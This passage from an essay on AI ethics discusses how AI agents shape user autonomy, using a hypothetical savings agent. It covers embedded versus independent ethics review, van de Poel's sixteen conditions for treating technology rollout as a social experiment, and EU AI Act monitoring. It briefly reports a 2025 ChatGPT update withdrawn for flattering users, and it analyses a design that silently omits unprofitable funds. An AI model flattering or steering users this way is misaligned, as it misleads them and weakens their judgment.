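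Designers then ask what type of influence the design has, which depends on how strong and how visible that influence is. A speed bump is coercive, because its influence is strong and drivers can see it. A seat-belt reminder is persuasive, because drivers notice it but can easily ignore it. A coffee machine in a company's hall is seductive, because it gets colleagues talking without their noticing why. Leaving the lift out of a building is decisive, because it makes everyone take the stairs but its influence is hidden.

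Finally, they ask whether the influence affects a person's experience, her actions, a society's shared ways of interpreting things, or its practices. Once they have a list of influences, they assess the intended and unintended effects, whether each type of influence is acceptable in that setting, and where it is likely to lead.

### The method applied to Mara's savings agent

A designer who went through these questions for the savings agent might produce the following list.

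| What the agent does | Where it acts | Type | What it touches | Design choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a recommendation before Mara has a view | Cognitive | Persuasive | Her experience, including her judgment of funds | Ask for her view first |
| Buys on Friday unless she objects | Contextual | Seductive | Her actions | Make large purchases only after she says yes |
| Leaves out funds that pay its maker nothing | Contextual | Decisive | Her actions | Say what is missing and let her search for it |
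| Calls her a cautious investor | Cognitive | Seductive | Her experience of herself | Describe her trades instead, and ask why she made them |
| Blocks sales after a market crash | Physical, as far as software can be | Coercive | Her actions | Block them only on terms she set beforehand |
| Makes it normal not to understand one's savings | Contextual | Seductive | Shared ideas of what adults should know | Offer a yearly review that couples or friends can do together |

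In the first row, the intended effect is to save Mara time, and the unintended effect is that she may stop forming her own views. After several years, she will probably be unable to judge whether to ignore the agent's recommendation, even though this type of influence looks harmless because she can see the recommendation and ignore it. So the agent should ask her which fund she would buy and why before showing its own choice next to hers.

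The agent shouldn't ask her first on every trade, or she will type anything to get past the question. Asking about four large purchases a year might be enough. She wouldn't learn who was right just by answering first. Jones and colleagues' participants also answered first, and they still needed feedback to tell good advice from bad. The agent would have to show her later how both choices turned out, and even then a single year's returns would be mostly luck. A more certain benefit is that her answers would record how well she could judge a fund in each year.

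The last row shows the method's limits. The makers of one product can't do much about what a whole society considers normal, and a yearly review would mainly attract people who were already interested. The types also depend on what the user notices. The Friday purchase is seductive only while Mara doesn't realize that her silence counts as a yes. The method also doesn't rank the items it lists by importance, so a team could spend months rewording "cautious" and leave the commission unchanged.

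*The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* (Jain, 2024) argues that threats to autonomy often come from design flaws rather than from AI itself. This is too optimistic about what designers can do. They can't abolish the commission, for example, because it is how the company makes money and only people outside the design team could make that decision.

### Whether someone inside the team can say no

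The design choices in the table don't include not building the technology. Verbeek argues that rejecting a technology remains possible, and that ethicists who give up an external position keep some critical distance and merely stop overestimating how much they have.

This reply confuses being outside technology with being outside the company. Nobody can judge a savings agent from outside all technology, but an independent reviewer only needs to be outside the company that makes it, as plenty of people are. She may use a savings agent herself and share its customers' assumptions, and still be free to write that the company's agent should not be launched.

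Ethicists who work inside a project are less free than outsiders. Breuer and colleagues collect experiences from earlier projects, where some embedded social scientists felt they had to avoid raising problems openly. Others found themselves in a service role, under pressure to help with grant paperwork or commercialization. This isn't inevitable, since Breuer and colleagues report trusting relationships from their own four years with a team developing robots for the care of older people. But trust can also make it harder to tell colleagues they should abandon their project.

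The work at Google shows how this pressure arises without anyone intending it. Lange and colleagues, most of whom are current or former Google staff, analyzed more than 70 ethics workshops with the company's engineering teams between 2019 and 2025. They list 24 ways such workshops fail. Engineers stop listening, for example, if the content seems unrelated to their work or they think the facilitators don't understand the technology. They engage more when ethical reflection seems to support what they are already trying to do.

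This is plausible, although the teams had volunteered and nobody formally measured the outcomes. It supports embedding ethicists in design teams, since an insider can learn the technology and pick the right moment to step in. But an ethicist who has to show that she supports the project's goals will find it hard to object to them. Lange and colleagues warn against hiding such disagreements, but an engineer who joined a workshop to improve a savings agent may still stop listening when the facilitator asks whether anyone should build one.

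Embedding ethicists in a project can also keep people from asking whether the system should be built. In *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023), Bleher and Braun point out that the problems that arise during engineering determine what an embedded ethicist works on. By the time engineering starts, someone has already decided to build the system. In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, ethicists embedded in a cancer research project acknowledge a similar risk, that reviewing one project at a time makes it easy to overlook the growing influence of large technology companies on health care. They still prefer to work from inside for now, because general principles don't settle the trade-offs that come up in practice.

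### Ethics teams in US research institutes

Keeping ethicists apart from developers has its own problems. *Report on the Conference on Ethical and Responsible Design* (Conklin, Bae and colleagues, 2024) summarizes what researchers from 14 of the US National AI Institutes, a group of research centers, reported at a May 2023 conference. In many institutes, one person or a small team did the ethics work and had little contact with everyone else. Some institutes assigned it to education or outreach staff, away from the people building AI systems. Others added an ethics team only after the institute was already planned.

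Participants found it especially hard to convince developers that ethics matters to a system's design as well as its use. Some institutes counted ethics work as service instead of research, so it helped researchers' careers less. Making everyone responsible for ethics is one remedy, but it requires people without ethics training to make judgments they may not be qualified to make. Participants also worried that industry partners would give ethical review a low priority to reach the market first.

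These accounts support embedding, but they are weaker evidence against independent review. The isolated ethics teams lacked an insider's knowledge, but they weren't independent either, because they belonged to the institutes they were trying to influence. Conklin and colleagues also don't describe any of them as able to stop a project. Stanford's review panel is separate from the researchers too, yet the researchers respond to it because their funding depends on it. The evidence is also limited to what participants said, with no count of how many institutes had each problem and no comparison of the systems the institutes built.

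### What an independent reviewer needs from the insider

An embedded ethicist and an independent reviewer can do different jobs. Willem and colleagues report that technical colleagues often want the embedded researcher to do what they believe is the job of an external ethics board, such as judging the ethics of their research. Willem and colleagues recommend defining her tasks clearly, mainly so that she has time for her own research. Clear tasks also help keep review independent, because a team that treats its own member as the judge may never face a reviewer with the authority to reject its work.

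An outside reviewer, however, depends on information from the ethicist inside the company. Suppose the ethicist in the savings company proposes asking customers for their view before showing a recommendation. The company tries it, finds that some customers leave for a rival, and drops it. A reviewer who sees only the finished agent won't know that a working alternative existed. Friedman and colleagues admit that ethical values can conflict with a company's economic aims, but argue that their method still helps by producing alternative designs. Citizens and politicians can then point to these designs when someone claims that the proposed one was the only reasonable choice, but only if they find out that the alternatives exist.

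Confidentiality is the main obstacle. Willem and colleagues consider it essential because partners who fear for their trade secrets won't talk openly in front of an ethicist. A company could agree to let the ethicist send the reviewer a record of each serious objection and the team's response, without the code or the business plan. It would have to agree before she starts work, because the manager who rejects her proposal may later decide whether to renew her contract.

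## Review while people are already using the system

A reviewer can't know before launch how ten years with the savings agent will change Mara, even with a full record of the designers' objections. Van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one, because people discover many of its effects only by living with it. He quotes a European expert group's 2007 warning that citizens routinely become subjects of such experiments "without negotiation".

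He wants to make the experiment deliberate. The savings company might offer its agent to 500 customers, then 10,000, then two million, watching for effects at each step and changing the agent in response. The idea draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who preferred small, correctable reforms to revolutionary ones, and on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought people with limited information can only "muddle through".

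Van de Poel calls a technology experimental as long as people have little experience of it in operation. Google's camera glasses were experimental in this sense, unlike a new bridge of a familiar design. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, people know a lot about running reactors but very little about storing waste safely for 10,000 years. Similarly, one year might be enough to learn whether the agent trades well, but learning how it affects customers' judgment would take much longer.

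### Why informed consent is not enough

Medical researchers ask each volunteer for informed consent, and the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed the same principle for new technologies. Van de Poel doubts that it can work, because often nobody can identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if someone could, each person affected would have a veto, however large the benefits to everybody else. Sunscreen with nanoparticles mainly puts its user at risk, so the user's consent might be enough. But a chemical plant endangers a whole town, and requiring everyone's consent would let a single resident block it.

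Martin and Schinzinger suggest that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to risk. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous may again be too strict, and he doubts that a majority decision would still be informed consent. The information people need may also not exist, because some risks of a new technology are still unknown.

He also finds consent "too specific and too narrow" as a basis for judging experiments. People can freely consent to an experiment that teaches nobody anything, or that gives all the hazards to one group and the benefits to another. This criticism applies however people consent, whereas the complaint about strictness applies only if everyone has to agree.

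### The sixteen conditions

Van de Poel examined three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics, then rewrote the articles for technologies whose risks may be unknown and may affect whole communities.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. Try other reasonable ways of learning about risks and benefits first. 2. Monitor data and risks, and protect privacy. 3. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. 4. Contain risks as far as reasonably possible. 5. Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. 6. Stay flexible and avoid lock-in. 7. Don't undermine resilience. |
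| Doing good | 8. Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. 9. Make clear who sets up, runs, monitors, evaluates, changes and stops the experiment. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. Inform the subjects. 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Let subjects influence the experiment, from its set-up to its end. 13. Let subjects withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Leave vulnerable people out, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit. 15. Distribute hazards and benefits fairly. 16. Make harm reversible, or compensate for it. |

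Condition 8 doesn't require the benefits to outweigh the risks, because nobody can calculate that balance while the risks are unknown. Condition 9 replaces the qualified investigator who runs a clinical trial. No single person runs the experiment with the bank's model, so the bank, the model's maker and any credit agency need to agree in advance who can stop it.

Van de Poel offers the conditions as a framework for argument rather than a checklist. Each one holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and people may revise the list as they gain experience. This flexibility is reasonable, but it also lets a company declare that a condition it finds inconvenient has been overridden, so someone outside the company should have to agree to any override.

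### What the autonomy conditions require

**Being informed** can mean knowing that one is in an experiment and what is still unknown. It can't mean knowing all the risks, because the condition would then fail for the same reason as informed consent. The savings company could tell new customers that it doesn't know whether long-term use will weaken their ability to judge a fund. The bank would have to tell applicants that it is trying out a model. Facebook's experiment on emotions would fail the condition because it was hidden from users.

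**Approval by a legitimate body** replaces individual consent with a collective decision, so a single resident can no longer veto the system. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority might then sacrifice a few people for the common good, which the conditions on influence, withdrawal and justice are meant to prevent. He doesn't specify which bodies count as legitimate. A parliament that passes a general law on credit scoring has approved a type of system, but it hasn't considered whether a particular bank should try a particular model on its applicants. A financial regulator that answers to parliament could consider this if it had enough staff.

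**Having a say** applies at every stage, including the decision to stop using the system. It gives even a group with little power a claim to influence, though not the veto that Collingridge wanted. "Can influence" is an easy standard to meet, and a company might argue that its feedback form is enough. A council with seats for customers would be better. For the bank's model, some of those seats should go to applicants who were refused, since existing borrowers are the people the model approved.

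**Withdrawing** is easiest for someone who chose the system. Mara can close her account with the savings company, though after ten years she may not know how to manage without it. With a mortgage, she can avoid the experiment only by not applying, unless the bank offers, on equal terms, an assessment that doesn't use the model.

Employees are in between. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues, 2023) applies van de Poel's framework to workplaces, with logistics warehouses as its case. It points out that unequal power can lead employees to do unwanted tasks that may not be in their contracts. Workers may also be unable to switch off a machine's automatic mode to regain control. The bank's loan officer has a contract and a salary, but he would probably lose his job if he refused to work with the score.

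A right to withdraw can't protect everyone, because some effects of delegation reach people who never take part. In this respect delegation is more like the chemical plant than the sunscreen. If most adults stop learning about money, schools may stop teaching it, which would also affect families that avoid savings agents.

### ChatGPT as a test case

OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users in 2026, meets some of these conditions better than others.

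OpenAI scaled up ChatGPT too quickly. It opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and much of the world was using it before anyone could study its longer-term effects. OpenAI introduces updates in smaller steps, but the steps can be too short or the tests can measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, it tried a new version on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the version to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. The company was more gradual with advertisements, which it began testing on some users in the United States in February 2026.

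That withdrawal shows that OpenAI can stop a change quickly and is sometimes willing to. Outsiders can also stop ChatGPT, which was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority intervened. So for faults that people notice, ChatGPT largely meets the condition on stopping. It is doubtful that ChatGPT meets it for effects that develop slowly, because users grow attached to a model. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company soon brought it back for paying customers.

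ChatGPT formally meets that condition for individual users, who can withdraw by deleting their accounts, but not for a job applicant whose recruiter pastes her résumé into the chat.

### Four procedures for AI in schools

Van de Poel's conditions are too general for an ethics committee deciding on a particular study. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which Van de Poel co-wrote, turns them into four procedures for testing AI in education. The procedures depend on how much a system automates, on a scale of six levels that the education researcher Inge Molenaar adapted from the car industry. At level 2, the AI system supplies supporting information and the teacher stays in full control. From level 4, the teacher sometimes leaves oversight to the system, and at level 6 the system controls everything.

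| Procedure | Levels 2 and 3 | Levels 4 and 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual testing: prototype trials, a field experiment, then one with a representative sample | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Detecting risks and side effects | Teachers and learners can easily report problems | Researchers actively look for problems, with additional consent | As at levels 4 and 5 |
| Explainability and severity | Researchers register in advance why they expect the system to work, who is responsible and when they would stop | The same | The same |
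| Democratic oversight | An ethics committee and a council of students and staff, with referral to a public committee possible from level 3 | Either body can refer the case to a public committee | Referral is compulsory |

Explainability here covers why a system helps people learn, as well as how it produces its outputs. Dekker and colleagues keep the explainability procedure the same at every risk level because a system at any level may be opaque. They make the other procedures stricter as risk rises, so that committees can deal quickly with low-risk studies. They also want researchers to look for side effects that a test of learning would miss, such as procrastination, dependence on the tool or less contact between students.

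Level 4 is a sensible place to draw the line, because from that level on nobody may be watching when the system goes wrong. But the scale measures how much formal control a teacher has, and Shaw and Nave's participants often followed a chatbot that had no formal control. A homework assistant that only offers answers might be rated level 2 and get the lightest scrutiny, even though students could stop thinking for themselves when they use it. A committee could correct for this by also considering how often students are likely to accept an answer without checking it.

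Nobody has yet tested the procedures in practice, and Dekker and colleagues worry that researchers will see them as one more requirement. The public committee would probably have to be a new national body. The procedures also cover a particular use of a tool, so they may miss other uses, such as students cheating with a feedback program. Many products will be in classrooms before any such trial begins, but Dekker and colleagues think a late trial is still worthwhile because public institutions could make their support depend on the result.

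### Catching values while they change

Monitoring can show that fewer customers check their agent's trades, but not whether they now care less about checking. Kudina and Verbeek's Google Glass study examines how people start to argue about a technology when they first encounter it, which avoids both guessing at future values and waiting until values have changed. If technologies help shape the standards by which people judge them, this should be visible in how people talk.

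Kudina and Verbeek collected 2,064 comments on one online video about Glass, studied 96 of them closely, and found that people meant several different things by "privacy". These differences matter to a reviewer because they can call for different safeguards. Someone who doesn't want a stranger to film her in a café needs a visible recording light, for example, while someone who distrusts Google with the footage needs limits on what the company may store. Reviewers would miss this difference if they surveyed people only on whether Glass threatened privacy.

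Kudina and Verbeek don't claim that the comments are representative. People choose whether to comment on a video, and many of those who did may never have worn the device. A single set of comments also can't show that a value has changed, because that requires evidence from at least two points in time. It can show which meanings people are using while the matter is still open. A reviewer then has to decide which of those meanings deserve protection, since counting comments can't settle that.

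A similar study of delegation to AI could start with what customers write when the savings company switches off approvals by default. Researchers would examine what customers mean by being "in control" of their money. One customer may mean that she approves each trade, another that she could stop the agent, and a third that her evenings are free again. The researchers would also record what people are embarrassed to hand over, what they regard as cheating, and whether they write "I bought" or "it bought".

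Repeating the study every year would make it far more useful. In the first year, most customers who feel in control might say it is because they approve the trades, and in the fifth year, because they can see their balance. If the share who feel in control stayed the same, an ordinary satisfaction survey would show no change. The researchers should also interview people who gave up the agent, people who never used it and, for the bank's model, people it refused, since few of them will write reviews.

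### The AI Act's duty to monitor

European law requires some review after release. Under Article 72 of the AI Act, whoever makes a high-risk system must collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan (European Commission, *Article 72*). The maker must use the data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Organizations that use the system may supply some of the data. According to *Chapter IX*, the purpose is to find out whether the system needs immediate corrective or preventive action.

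The 2026 amendment gave companies more freedom in how they monitor their systems. The Commission was going to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. Now it has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. The European Union justifies the change as letting companies fit monitoring to their own organization.

The delay also affects Article 72, although the amendment didn't postpone the chapter that contains it. The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation on the proposed amendment, explains that duties elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect while no system counts as high-risk. Its example is Article 86, the right to an explanation. For credit scoring, such duties will have no practical effect until December 2, 2027.

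Most AI systems will never be subject to the duty. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists chatbots among the systems that mainly have to be transparent, for instance by telling people they aren't talking to a human. While preparing the law, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it. Mara's savings agent doesn't count as high-risk either, so nobody is required to monitor how it affects her.

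Even where the duty applies, it concerns the system's performance, not the user's. The maker of the bank's model might still have to act if loan officers lost the skill to oversee it, because the Act requires systems to allow effective oversight. But the maker won't see that loss in the model's accuracy figures.

### Measuring what people can do without the system

In *The Ethics of Integration*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, Yiadom argues that hospitals should evaluate how AI changes the work around it. A program that summarizes patients' records may be accurate and still change what doctors pay attention to or look up. She wants hospitals to monitor how often staff override a system, whether they feel able to override it, how its function changes over time, and how it affects different groups of patients.

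Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If loan officers overrule 2% of scores, the model may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking the scores. The bank could find out which by including invented applications with obvious errors in a training session and counting how many the officers catch. It shouldn't plant errors in real applications, because an applicant could lose a flat if an officer missed one.

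The most direct measure of lost skill is how people perform when the system is off, which is what the Polish and Norwegian researchers recorded for colonoscopies. The savings company could do this if it introduced the agent in steps. Suppose it takes 400 people who want the agent, draws lots, and gives it to half of them now and to the other half in a year. Everyone first compares 20 pairs of funds without help, and both groups get an average of 14 right. A year later, the agent's users get 12 right and those still waiting get 14.5. Then

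effect of the agent = change among users − change among those waiting = (12 − 14) − (14.5 − 14) = −2.5.

Without the waiting group, the company would have put the loss at 2 points and missed the half point that people gained by managing their own savings. Scaling up slowly therefore limits harm and also provides a comparison group, which disappears once everyone has the agent. Few customers would wait ten years for the agent, so to study longer use, the company could give it to everyone and ask a randomly chosen half for their own view before each large purchase.

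A test of skill covers only part of autonomy, so a monitoring plan would need other measures too.

| What to measure | How | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Performance without the system, compared with before | People who expect a test may practice for it |
| Judging the system | Share of planted errors that people catch in practice sessions | They may be more alert than on an ordinary day |
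| Confidence | How sure people are, compared with how often they are right | They may be rating the system instead of themselves |
| Ability to leave | Time and money it takes to switch the system off, and how people manage afterwards | Those who leave may be the most skilled |
| Standards | What people think they ought to understand or decide, asked every year | They may use the same words with a new meaning |

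The same plan wouldn't measure how the bank's model affects applicants. The bank would need to count how many refused applicants learned the reason, how many got a person to reconsider, and how often that changed the result. It would also have to keep track of some of them afterwards, though they would have no further reason to answer its letters.

### Who bears the risk

It is fair to ask why Mara should have to find the faults in a product that someone else sells. Reviewing a system while people are using it seems to turn the public into test subjects and to let companies learn from the harm people suffer.

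People bear this risk whenever a company releases something with unknown effects, whether or not anyone reviews it. With monitoring, somebody may at least notice the harm and stop it. This justifies monitoring a system that is already in use, but not releasing one on the grounds that it will be monitored. A company could easily use a monitoring plan as an excuse to skip earlier tests.

Van de Poel's first condition rules that out, because it requires people to try other reasonable ways of learning first. The bank could run its model for six months without showing anyone the scores, then compare them with the officers' decisions and with what borrowers repaid. No applicant would be worse off, but the bank wouldn't learn how officers behave once they see the scores. That is the only question for which it would need to experiment on real applications.

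Expanding in small steps also limits the damage. If a flaw costs each customer €200, a trial with 500 people puts €100,000 at risk, while a full launch to two million customers puts €400 million at risk. Small steps help only with flaws that appear during the trial. If customers lose judgment by using the system, but the loss takes ten years to show, all two million will have been exposed by then, unless the company expands more slowly than any competitor would.

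The objection is hardest to answer when one group takes the risk and another benefits. Customers who try the savings agent early may get lower fees. Applicants whom the bank's model wrongly refuses get nothing, while the bank saves on salaries. Under the conditions on justice, the bank would owe these applicants compensation, which it could fund with part of the money it saved. Once it had corrected the model, it could also reconsider every refusal from the trial period without waiting for anyone to appeal.

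Compensation works badly for changes in skills and values. A customer who no longer minds that she can't judge a fund won't file a claim. The savings company would have to act on the test results instead, by paying for lessons or bringing back the approvals, even if its customers said they were happy.
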